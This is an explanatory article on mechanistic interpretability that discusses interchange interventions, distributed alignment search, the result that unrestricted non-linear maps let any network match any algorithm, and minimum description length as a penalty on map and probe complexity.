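# Using description length to penalise complex maps in neural network interpretability

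## What is an interpretive map, and what does a code length measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. Anyone who has a network's files can inspect every number it computes, but those numbers come in long unlabelled lists, whereas an algorithm's variables have meanings, such as "these two objects are equal" or "this sentence contains a negation". A researcher who claims that a network runs some algorithm therefore needs a function from the numbers to the variables, called an *interpretive map*. A sufficiently elaborate map can carry out the algorithm's computation by itself, in which case a match between its outputs and the algorithm's variables is not evidence about the network. Minimum description length (MDL), a theory of statistical inference that measures complexity in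 bits, is one candidate for measuring how much of the computation the map does.

### Activations and algorithms

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its *activation*. The activations of a 16-neuron layer form a vector, which is a point in 16-dimensional space. Different inputs produce different points.

Researchers write the hypothesised algorithm as a small causal graph, with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables determine which. A common example is the *hierarchical equality task*, which psychologists devised as a test of relational reasoning. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the correct answer is True if x1 = x2 and x3 = x4 are both true or both false, and False otherwise. For example, the answer is False for (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and True for (triangle, square, triangle,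 square). The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 records whether x1 = x2, Y2 records whether x3 = x4, and the output node compares Y1 with Y2.

Other algorithms also give the right answer on every input. One computes only Y1 and does everything else in a single final step. Another copies x1 to an intermediate node and does all the comparing at the end. Testing a network's answers therefore can't distinguish these algorithms, because they differ only in what would happen if someone changed an intermediate variable.

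### Reading and writing

Interpretive maps come in two main kinds. A *probe* is a model that a researcher trains to predict a label from a network's activations, without changing the network. For hierarchical equality, one would run the network on many inputs, record the first-layer vector each time, label it by whether x1 = x2, and fit a classifier to the labelled vectors. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the layer contains the information, but later layers may not use it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of a language model with one extra neuron, which registers grammatical gender but has no outgoing connections. A probe could predict gender from that neuron without error, yet deleting the neuron would not change the model's output.

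An *alignment map* has to support writing to the activation vector as well as reading from it. It is an invertible function that re-expresses the vector in new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. She can then change the coordinates for one variable and apply the inverse function to get an activation vector in the original coordinates, from which the network can continue computing.

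The standard alteration is the *interchange intervention*, which takes the value of a variable from one input (the source) and inserts it into the processing of another (the base). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a network whose weights are set by hand so that the first four neurons of the first hidden layer carry Y1 and the next four carry Y2. The base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). An intervention on Y1 then goes as follows.

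1. Run the algorithm on the base. Y1 is True, Y2 is False, and the output is False.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note Y1, which is False, since a square is not a triangle.
3. Run the algorithm on the base again with Y1 forced to False. Y2 is still False, so the two now agree and the output flips to True.
4. Run the network on the source and record the four activations that stand for Y1.
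5. Run the network on the base, overwrite those four activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.
6. Check whether the network's output is also True.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations when Y1 and Y2 each take their value from a separate source. The handcrafted network matches the algorithm on all of them. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the ordinary accuracy of the network's answers. On a task with two balanced answers, a score of about 50% is no better than guessing.

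### Finding the map by training it

In the handcrafted network each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks are seldom so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the hidden activations are

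h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,

which is just the point (p, q) turned through 20 degrees. The network outputs true when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, and it gets all four inputs right.

Suppose that h1 stands for p and h2 for q. We can test this map by taking the base input (false, true) and swapping in the value of p from the source input (true, true). In the algorithm, p becomes true and q is already true, so the output is true. In the network, h1 from the source is 0.60 and h2 from the base is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the output is false and the interpretation fails. If we instead rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before the swap, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. We replace the first coordinate and rotate the vector forward again, which gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, which exceeds the threshold, so the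 output is true and matches the algorithm. The two tests use the same network and algorithm, so the change of map alone explains their different results.

Nobody knows the right angle in advance for a real network, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, finds it by training. The researcher freezes the network and the algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many coordinates each variable gets, leaving only a rotation of the layer's activations to learn. For many combinations of base and source, DAS rotates the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's output under the same swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to improve the agreement.

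They tried this on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. In the first layer, with eight coordinates for each of Y1 and Y2, the best rotation reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to a learned rotation reached 0.73. The same two-variable algorithm scored 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. The rival algorithm, which copies x1 to an intermediate node, stayed near 0.50 in every layer. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation. They show that, at least in a network of this size, searching over rotations does not make every algorithm fit every layer.

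In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation to test whether a variable, once found, splits into simpler ones. The coordinates for x1 = x2 did not split into representations of the objects; the attempt scored about 0.51. In a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence entails another, a variable for "this word entails that word" had a perfect IIA of 1.00, but it split almost completely into the identities of the two words, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. A perfect IIA was therefore compatible with two rather different accounts of what the coordinates held.

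Geiger and colleagues also tested untrained networks. In small ones, no rotation could raise IIA above chance, which they take as a check that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. But IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. This is a reason for caution, because a wider layer gives the search more rotations to try, and some of the extra agreement came from the search alone.

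Rotations are still in use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes DAS as confining a causal variable to a low-rank subspace, meaning a few of the many directions in activation space. But an alignment map doesn't have to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare three classes of increasing power. The weakest is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are. Next are rotations, and then reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations as well as turn it. Choosing a class means assuming something about how networks store information. A class that contains a weaker one can always match its best score and will usually beat it. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions any network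 matches any algorithm. They conclude that once maps no longer have to be linear, there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

This problem is familiar in statistics. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can be fitted exactly to any n points, so an exact fit is not evidence that the polynomial is a good model of the data. Minimum description length (MDL) is one of the standard solutions.

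### From probabilities to bits

MDL treats a hypothesis as a way of sending data in fewer bits. A code assigns each possible message a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. MDL uses *prefix codes*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. For example, 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 don't, because 01 starts with 0.

A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords. Lengths L(z) belong to some prefix code if and only if the sum of 2^(−L(z)) over all messages z is at most 1, a condition called the Kraft inequality. Probabilities satisfy the same constraint, so every probability distribution P corresponds to a code with lengths −log₂ P(z), and every code corresponds to a distribution (which may add up to less than 1). For example, a message of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Lengths needn't be whole numbers,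 since rounding adds at most one bit to the entire transmission. If a classifier gave the true label a probability of 90%, sending that label takes 0.15 bits. It takes 1 bit if the probability was 50%, and 6.6 bits if the classifier made a confident mistake and gave the true label only 1%.

Sender and receiver must agree on the code before they see the data. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that a code chosen afterwards can always give the codeword "1" to whatever occurred, and the resulting compression means nothing. Under a code fixed beforehand, the probability of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million, so compression can count as evidence of structure.

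The training loss in DAS is already a code length. It is the sum of −log p over the interventions, where p is the probability that the network, after the swap, assigns to the algorithm's output. With base-2 logarithms, this is the number of bits needed to send the algorithm's outputs to someone who already has the inputs, the network and the rotation. The loss doesn't include the bits needed to send the rotation.

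A *two-part code* puts the missing cost back. The first part of the message describes a model M, the second describes the data D with the model's help, and the total length is

L(M) + L(D|M).

In its simplest form, MDL picks the model with the smallest total code length. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states the broader principle that the best explanation of the data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. The two-part code is the simplest code that fits this principle. Others, such as the prequential codes common in work on probes, don't encode the model separately.

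A small example shows the trade-off. It is modelled on one in Grünwald's tutorial, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. A sender has to transmit 200 binary symbols, 50 of them 1s, and the receiver already knows the symbol that came just before the first. The next symbol is a 1 in 30 of the 150 cases that follow a 0, or 20%, and in 20 of the 50 cases that follow a 1, or 40%. The simple model treats the symbols as tosses of one biased coin and needs one number, the overall frequency of 25%. The more complex model has a coin for each preceding symbol and needs two numbers. It fits better because, in this sequence, a 1 is more likely after a 1 than after a 0.

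The sender can send a frequency as a count between 0 and 200, which takes log₂ 201 = 7.65 bits because there are 201 possibilities. She could also agree with the receiver beforehand to use only multiples of 5%. There are 21 of those, so each frequency would take 4.39 bits. All three frequencies happen to be multiples of 5%, so the fit is no worse. Either way, she needs one more bit to say which model she is using. The table omits this bit because it is the same for both.

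| Model | Code for each frequency | L(M) | L(D\|M) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin | exact count | 7.65 | 162.26 | 169.91 |
| Two coins | exact count | 15.30 | 156.84 | 172.14 |
| One coin | steps of 5% | 4.39 | 162.26 | 166.65 |
| Two coins | steps of 5% | 8.78 | 156.84 | 165.62 |

With exact counts, the second coin saves 5.42 bits on the data but takes 7.65 bits to describe. The better-fitting model gives the longer message, so we reject it under MDL. If the sequence were ten times as long with the same proportions, the second coin would save 54 bits and take 11 to describe, so it would be well worth including. Under MDL, an extra number belongs in the model when there is enough data for it to save more bits than it takes to describe.

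In the bottom half of the table, which uses the coarser grid, the second coin gives the shorter description of the same data by about one bit. Both codes are reasonable, though the coarse one is closer to what theory recommends, since 200 tosses could hardly distinguish the coins described by neighbouring exact counts. Grünwald notes that there is essentially one sensible code for the data given a probabilistic model, with length −log₂ P(D|M), but a given model can have a short description under one code and a long one under another, and the simple two-part principle offers no clear guidance on which to use. The researcher has to supply the *codebook*, the rule that fixes how many bits are needed to describe each possible model.

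### The ideal code and why nobody can use it

*Kolmogorov complexity* is the closest thing to a measure of code length that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of codebook. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on some fixed general-purpose machine. Ten thousand bits that repeat 0001 have a very low K, since a one-line loop prints them. Ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about ten thousand, because no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain that K(x) is, up to a constant, the length of the shortest two-part code for x, in which one part specifies a machine that captures the regularities and the other is the input that makes this machine print x. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that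 doesn't depend on x, namely the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can dominate the result for short ones.

A worse obstacle is that no program can compute K for every object. Suppose one could. Then another program could go through the whole numbers in order until it found the first whose complexity is at least m, and print it. This second program would have a fixed length c, plus at most about 2 log₂ m bits to specify m. For large m, that total is less than m, which contradicts the number's complexity being at least m. Any program that prints x still gives an upper bound on K(x), namely the program's length, but there is no general way to find out whether a shorter one exists.

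Practical MDL therefore uses narrower codes, whose lengths people can compute but which will miss some regularities. Measuring an interpretation in bits requires the same compromise. For example, to state in full the interpretation whose rotation brought IIA to 1.00 in the first layer of the 16-neuron network, one has to give the causal graph, the layer (one of three, so log₂ 3 or about 1.6 bits), the number of coordinates for each variable, the rotation, and any interventions on which the network and algorithm still disagree. The rotation is presumably by far the largest item, and its size depends on how one writes it down. A rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable angles. But when Y1 and Y2 take eight coordinates each, rotating the coordinates within either group of eight doesn't affect any interchange intervention, so 64 numbers are enough to specify everything the test can detect.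 A researcher therefore has to decide which parts of an interpretation to count, and in what code.

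## Why does an unrestricted map make every interpretation come out true?

An interchange intervention usually puts a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, because part of the activation vector comes from one input and the rest from another. The alignment map determines this state, because its inverse converts the swapped coordinates back into activations. A researcher who can use any invertible function as the map can therefore choose, for each swap separately, a state in which the network happens to give the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem based on this observation.

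### A lookup table for four inputs

The following example uses the same construction as their paper but is far smaller than any example there. A network has two binary inputs, p and q, and two hidden neurons, h1 and h2. It copies p to h1 and q to h2, and it outputs true when h1 exceeds 0.5, so its output equals p regardless of q.

Another algorithm gets the same answers in a roundabout way. It computes an intermediate variable Y, which is 1 if p and q differ and 0 if they are the same. Then it compares Y with q and outputs true if they differ. The second comparison undoes the first, so the output is always p.

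We should not conclude that the network runs this algorithm, because the network never combines p with q. The interpretation fails under simple maps, as it should. Whether h1 or h2 stands for Y, the network and the algorithm agree on 8 of the 16 pairs of base and source, which is no better than guessing. No rotation of the axes makes them agree on all 16. For example, with base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), Y becomes 1 in the algorithm while q stays 0, so the output is true. In the network, with the axes rotated by an angle θ, the swap changes h1 from 0 to sin θ cos θ, which is never more than 0.5, so the output is false.

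A lookup table does better. Number the inputs from 1 to 4, and let the map send the hidden state of input i to the coordinates (i, i). The first coordinate stands for Y and determines its value, which is 0 for inputs 1 and 4 and 1 for inputs 2 and 3. The second coordinate is left over. Swapping Y from source j into base i gives the coordinates (j, i). When i and j differ, no ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it corresponds to. We run the algorithm on the swap and assign the pair to any unused hidden state with h1 above 0.5 if the algorithm's output is true, or below 0.5 if it is false. For instance, the pair (2, 1) could go to the hidden state (0.9, 0.3).

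| Base | Source 1 (Y = 0) | Source 2 (Y = 1) | Source 3 (Y = 1) | Source 4 (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: p = 0, q = 0 | *false* | true | true | false |
| 2: p = 0, q = 1 | true | *false* | false | true |
| 3: p = 1, q = 0 | false | true | *true* | false |
| 4: p = 1, q = 1 | true | false | false | *true* |

In the four italic entries, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. The network still outputs p, which is correct because the algorithm also outputs p. We chose the other twelve entries to be correct, so all sixteen are correct and IIA is 100%.

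The comparison of p with q now happens entirely in the table. We had to run the algorithm on every swap to fill the table in, so the agreement is not evidence about the network. Stating the twelve free answers takes twelve bits, the same number as listing the algorithm's outputs without mentioning a network. The table also grows quickly. For hierarchical equality with three shapes and 81 inputs, it would have 6,480 free entries for one variable and 531,360 for two variables in the same layer.

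### The five assumptions

Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues generalises this construction to networks with many layers and algorithms with many variables. Under five assumptions, any network and any algorithm for the same task agree on every interchange intervention if a suitable invertible map is chosen for each layer. This includes nested interventions, in which the inserted value itself comes from a run with an intervention.

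1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each answer the network could give, some activation vector in that layer leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's arrows, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
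5. The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. There are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many states to label, so the map can give every state its own number in every coordinate, like the (i, i) above. Since no layer loses information, this number identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far. A swap overwrites the coordinates of some variables, but the spare coordinate still identifies the base input. This is how the table in the toy network can depend on the base's q.

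The hidden states for the table come from the reachability assumption. If one activation vector makes the network answer "true", so do all vectors close enough to it, because the network is continuous. Each answer therefore has uncountably many suitable states, and the table needs only countably many. The network has to solve the task because the map cannot influence the italic entries.

These assumptions are hard to dispute. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, almost surely loses no information when its weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, ten times with different random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. Reachability can fail in principle, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow for every word in a large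 vocabulary to be the top prediction, but in practice models seem able to produce every word.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

### Learned maps on trained and untrained networks

They repeated the original distributed alignment search experiments on hierarchical equality to find out how much of this carries over to maps learned from data. The network was a perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) the same size as the original, and each object was a list of four random numbers. For the identity map, a greedy search chose the neurons for each variable. The linear map was a rotation that could include a reflection, and the non-linear map was a reversible network with ten layers. They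 fitted the maps on 1,280,000 interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

With linear maps, IIA for the two-variable algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original experiments. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The same happened with the algorithm that computes only Y1. The drop was therefore partly a result of restricting the map to rotations, and can't be attributed entirely to information about the two equalities becoming harder to access as it moves through the network.

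Non-linear maps also worked on untrained networks. In the first layer of a randomly initialised perceptron, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the two-variable algorithm. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually as the perceptron was trained. The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. But that failure matters only when base and source are the same input, which almost never happens when both are drawn at random. A random network still passes on most of the information in its input, so a powerful map can presumably compute whether x1 = x2 and then set activations that produce the right answer.

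Nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained network in these experiments was using, so Sutter and colleagues ran another set in which they did know. The task has six objects, x1 to x6, and the answer is true if x3 = x4 and at least one of x1 = x2 and x5 = x6 holds. One algorithm, And-Or, computes "x3 = x4" and "x1 = x2 or x5 = x6", and returns true if both hold. The other, And-Or-And, computes "x1 = x2 and x3 = x4" and "x3 = x4 and x5 = x6", and returns true if at least one holds. The researchers trained one network to hold the variables of And-Or in its second layer, and another to hold those of And-Or-And. Then they froze both networks and looked for both algorithms in each.

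With linear maps, each network's own algorithm matched perfectly in the second layer, while the wrong algorithm scored only about 0.65 in the And-Or network and about 0.75 in the And-Or-And network. With a reversible network as the map, this difference vanished in the And-Or network and almost vanished in the And-Or-And network. This is stronger evidence than the untrained perceptrons provide, because the researchers had built in the difference that the non-linear map hid. The map also hid the difference on new interventions, so memorising the training examples doesn't explain the result.

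Sutter and colleagues found much the same in language models. In *indirect object identification*, a model completes a sentence that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi giving something to somebody, so the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. They looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is convenient for such a study because its makers published copies of each model from many stages of training.

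Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It also aligned with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, though less well than before their training. The researchers suggest that small models saturate late in training, which may make the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

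The change in how complex the map must be is clearest in the 410M model, which begins to get the task right only around training step 3,000. IIA was nearly perfect at every step, including before training, when the map was an eight-layer reversible network. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. A linear map's scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Most of these results held across five versions of the model trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task, and in another the researchers found no good alignment, which they attributed to poor tuning of the map.

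As the model learned, a less complex map was therefore enough for a match. This may mean that the map performed the task at first and the model later took it over. Sutter and colleagues describe a similar intuition, that the linear map is the trustworthy one because its score follows the model's performance, but they write that they can't make it formal. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

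### When the match breaks down

In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, neither the linear nor the non-linear map aligned the algorithm with the untrained 410M model. With the trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The match with the untrained model had evidently depended on the particular names, much as the toy table depends on its four numbered inputs. This is the paper's best evidence that changing the inputs can expose a map that does the computation itself, although it comes from one algorithm and one size of model.

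The algorithm for hierarchical equality that copies x1 did not fit even on familiar kinds of input. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the trained perceptron seems to meet the theorem's assumptions. (The inputs are real numbers, which are uncountable, but a computer can store only finitely many of them.)

Sutter and colleagues found that IIA on the training data was no higher than 0.55 with the full 1,280,000 training interventions, but exceeded 0.99 with only 1,000. The reversible network could apparently memorise a small set of interventions but not a large one. The perceptron also makes this algorithm particularly hard to fit. To swap x1, a map has to distinguish inputs with different objects even if their equalities are the same, and the perceptron puts such inputs very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two inputs that agreed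 on both equalities was about 0.0003, compared with about 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on at least one. The information about x1 is still there, but a map would have to separate nearly identical points to recover it.

The limited size of the reversible network thus worked as a rough penalty on complexity. It excluded this algorithm, but not the wrong algorithm in the And-Or and And-Or-And networks. A learned map may fail because it is too weak or succeed because it is too strong, and IIA alone isn't enough to tell whether either has happened.

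### The same argument about rocks and Turing machines

Philosophers met this difficulty before it arose in neural network interpretability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem with the "triviality arguments" of Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). Putnam and Searle argued against the view that a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Suppose a computation passes through the states A, B, A and C. A rock warming in the sun is in a different physical state at each of four moments. If we label these states A, B, A and C, then on this view the rock has carried out the computation.

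One objection is that we made up the labels afterwards, and that they don't determine what the rock would have done if the computation had started in state B. David Chalmers (1996) answered the triviality arguments by requiring more structure than a list of labels for a rock provides. On his account, the computation's state has several components, each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror those between the components.

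The lookup table for the toy network comes much closer to satisfying it. Y has its own coordinate, and changing that coordinate makes the network produce the output the algorithm would produce. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than earlier ones, and one that plausibly applies to all the causal accounts of implementation that philosophers have proposed. In their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, which are invertible redescriptions of the system's variables. If the class contains every such translation, then under the theorem's assumptions every network implements every algorithm for its task.

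The same problem arises in theoretical computer science. Showing that one machine simulates another requires an *encoder*, which translates the states of the simulated machine into states of the simulator, and a *decoder*, which translates them back. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) point out that earlier definitions of simulation often put no limit on how complex the encoder and decoder could be. Their example is a Turing machine that does almost nothing. Its tape contains a description s of some starting state, followed by a 0, and the machine adds a 1 to the end at every step. The decoder reads s, counts the 1s, and runs a universal Turing machine (one that can carry out any computation) from s for that number of steps. The decoded state is always correct, so the trivial machine simulates the universal one under the unrestricted definition, even though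 it serves only as a memory and a counter.

Cotler and Rezchikov sum up the lesson in a schematic inequality. If machine T2 simulates machine T1 through a decoder D, then

max{Complexity(T2), Complexity(D)} ≥ Complexity(T1).

If the decoder is at least as complex as T1, the inequality holds whatever T2 is, so a successful simulation is no evidence about T2. If the decoder is less complex than T1, T2 must be at least as complex as T1. The same argument applies to interpretability, where the network is T2, the hypothesised algorithm is T1 and the interpretive map is the decoder. A match is therefore evidence about the network only if the map is simpler than the algorithm.

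Cotler and Rezchikov solve this problem by limiting running time. The encoder must finish within a time that depends on the length of its input, and the decoder within a time that depends on the length of its output. The trivial machine's decoder breaks this rule. If the universal machine leaves a state s unchanged, the decoder's output for s stays the same length forever, but the decoder takes longer and longer as the number of 1s grows. Requiring both machines to halt at the same moment would also rule out the example, but Cotler and Rezchikov want a definition that also covers continuous physical systems, for which halting has no natural meaning.

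Their definition separates systems that compute from systems that don't. They prove that some smooth transformations of a disc can simulate a universal Turing machine even with small errors in the encoded state, and that no transformation that preserves volume within a region of finite volume can do so. Requiring this tolerance for error would exclude the map in the proof of Theorem 1. That map treats a countable set of points specially and leaves most of the space where it was, so the slightest disturbance to an activation vector can ruin the match. The requirement would not obviously exclude the reversible networks from the experiments, because those are continuous functions.

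Cotler and Rezchikov limit the decoder's running time but not its size. A penalty on description length would hardly affect the trivial machine's decoder, which is a short program consisting of a universal machine's rules and a loop. An interpretive map could evade a length penalty in the same way. It could recover the input from the activations, run the hypothesised algorithm itself, and search for activations that make the network give the right output. Because the sender and receiver both have the network, the instruction "try inputs until one reproduces these activations" is short, though it might take impossibly long to carry out. A length penalty is effective against lookup tables, but it may need to be combined with a limit on running time to rule out short programs that do a lot of computing.

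### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map between them is gerrymandered, such as a lookup table, although one could respond to the theorem by denying this. They argue that if the point of a causal account is control, there is nothing wrong with such a map, because it specifies how to make the network behave as the algorithm would under any change to the algorithm's variables, and it lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. But they reject the assumption that every true claim of this kind explains much.

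Researchers observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour, but they want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results, we would expect her to cope when up and down arrows replace the faces, because she only has to recognise whether two arrows match and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If she fails, we conclude that she had learned something narrower.

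The lookup table fails the same test. If we give the toy network the new input p = 0.8, q = 0, its hidden state is (0.8, 0). The table has no entry for that state, so the interpretation with Y makes no prediction. The simpler interpretation, in which h1 carries p and the network outputs true when p is large enough, predicts the answer correctly. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues' (2025) experiments on language models, in which causal variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task. One variant changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers.

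The reply is good, but the experiments only partly support it. The test with separate names does, because only the map for the untrained model failed there. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the maps are hard to learn, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies x1, but reversible networks matched the other algorithms for hierarchical equality almost perfectly in every layer of the trained perceptron. The wrong algorithms in the And-Or and And-Or-And networks are an even harder case for the reply, because they fitted new interventions as well as the right ones did, or nearly as well. Those interventions came from the same distribution as the training data, so to tell the algorithms apart by prediction, one would have to find a different kind of input on which their predictions differ.

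A simple map can also be suspicious. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. D1 records whether x1 = x2, and D2 holds the final answer, which the output node copies. The algorithm with two equalities instead uses Y1, which records whether x1 = x2, and Y2, which records whether x3 = x4. We can redescribe the circuit as this algorithm in a single step, by keeping D1 as Y1 and replacing D2 with "D1 and D2 are equal", which is exactly Y2. But interventions then become odd, because setting Y1 by hand in the original circuit means fixing D1 and also rewiring D2 so that it depends only on x3 and x4. Geiger and colleagues think that our reluctance to call this the same algorithm comes from our sense of what makes a good explanation.

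One simple fix would be to allow only linear maps. These can mislead too, but they did separate And-Or from And-Or-And. However, some networks store information in ways that no linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's magnitude, so two symbols in different positions could lie along the same line. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has been found to be represented non-linearly. They expect the right class of maps to differ between kinds of system and between tasks.

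Sutter and colleagues likewise recommend deciding case by case. A researcher with reason to believe that a network stores the relevant variables linearly can restrict the map to linear functions, and anyone else has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues add that researchers working with probes had the same debate some years earlier and never settled it. One proposal from that debate was to measure a probe's description length.

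## How is the code length of a probe computed, and what has it shown?

The debate about probes began in the late 2010s, when researchers were training classifiers, called probes, on the activations of language models to predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The probes usually did well, but Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that they also did surprisingly well on networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about grammar, so the probes must have been learning much of the task themselves.

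### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They took a part-of-speech task with 45 tags and made a random version of it, called a *control task*, by assigning each word in the vocabulary one random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. If "run" is assigned the tag for adjectives, every "run" in the corpus counts as an adjective. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its activations and memorise that word's tag, and it can only guess on words missing from the training data. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

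The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its embedding layer (layer 0) gives each word a vector that does not depend on the neighbouring words, and two further layers use the rest of the sentence. On layer 1, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the control tags right. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer therefore added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the control tags, which are random and have to be memorised. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the larger probe did slightly better on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

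Hewitt and Liang made their probe more selective by cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10, which lowered accuracy on the control tags to 80.6% while accuracy on the real tags stayed at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, was the most popular way of keeping probes simple at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. In practice, a researcher has to search through sizes and settings for a selective probe. Comparing accuracies alone can't replace this search, because higher accuracy may come with lower selectivity. With the linear probe, layer 1 had slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

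Another problem with control tasks is that accuracy on random labels evidently depends on how easily a probe can recognise words in the activations, as well as on how much the probe can memorise. Control tasks assume that it measures only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a trained model and a random one, and control accuracy was substantially lower on the random model with all three probing methods. Control tasks are still common. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses selectivity for part-of-speech probes, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) retrains its probes on randomly permuted labels as a sanity check.

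### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring a probe in bits instead. In their setting, Alice has the activations x and the labels y, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. Without a probe she can use a *uniform code*, which takes n log₂ K bits for n labels with K possible values. If she and Bob already shared a trained probe, she could send the labels in

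−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's usual loss. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, because he doesn't have the labels that Alice trained it on. She has to get the probe to him somehow, and the cost of doing so counts towards the total.

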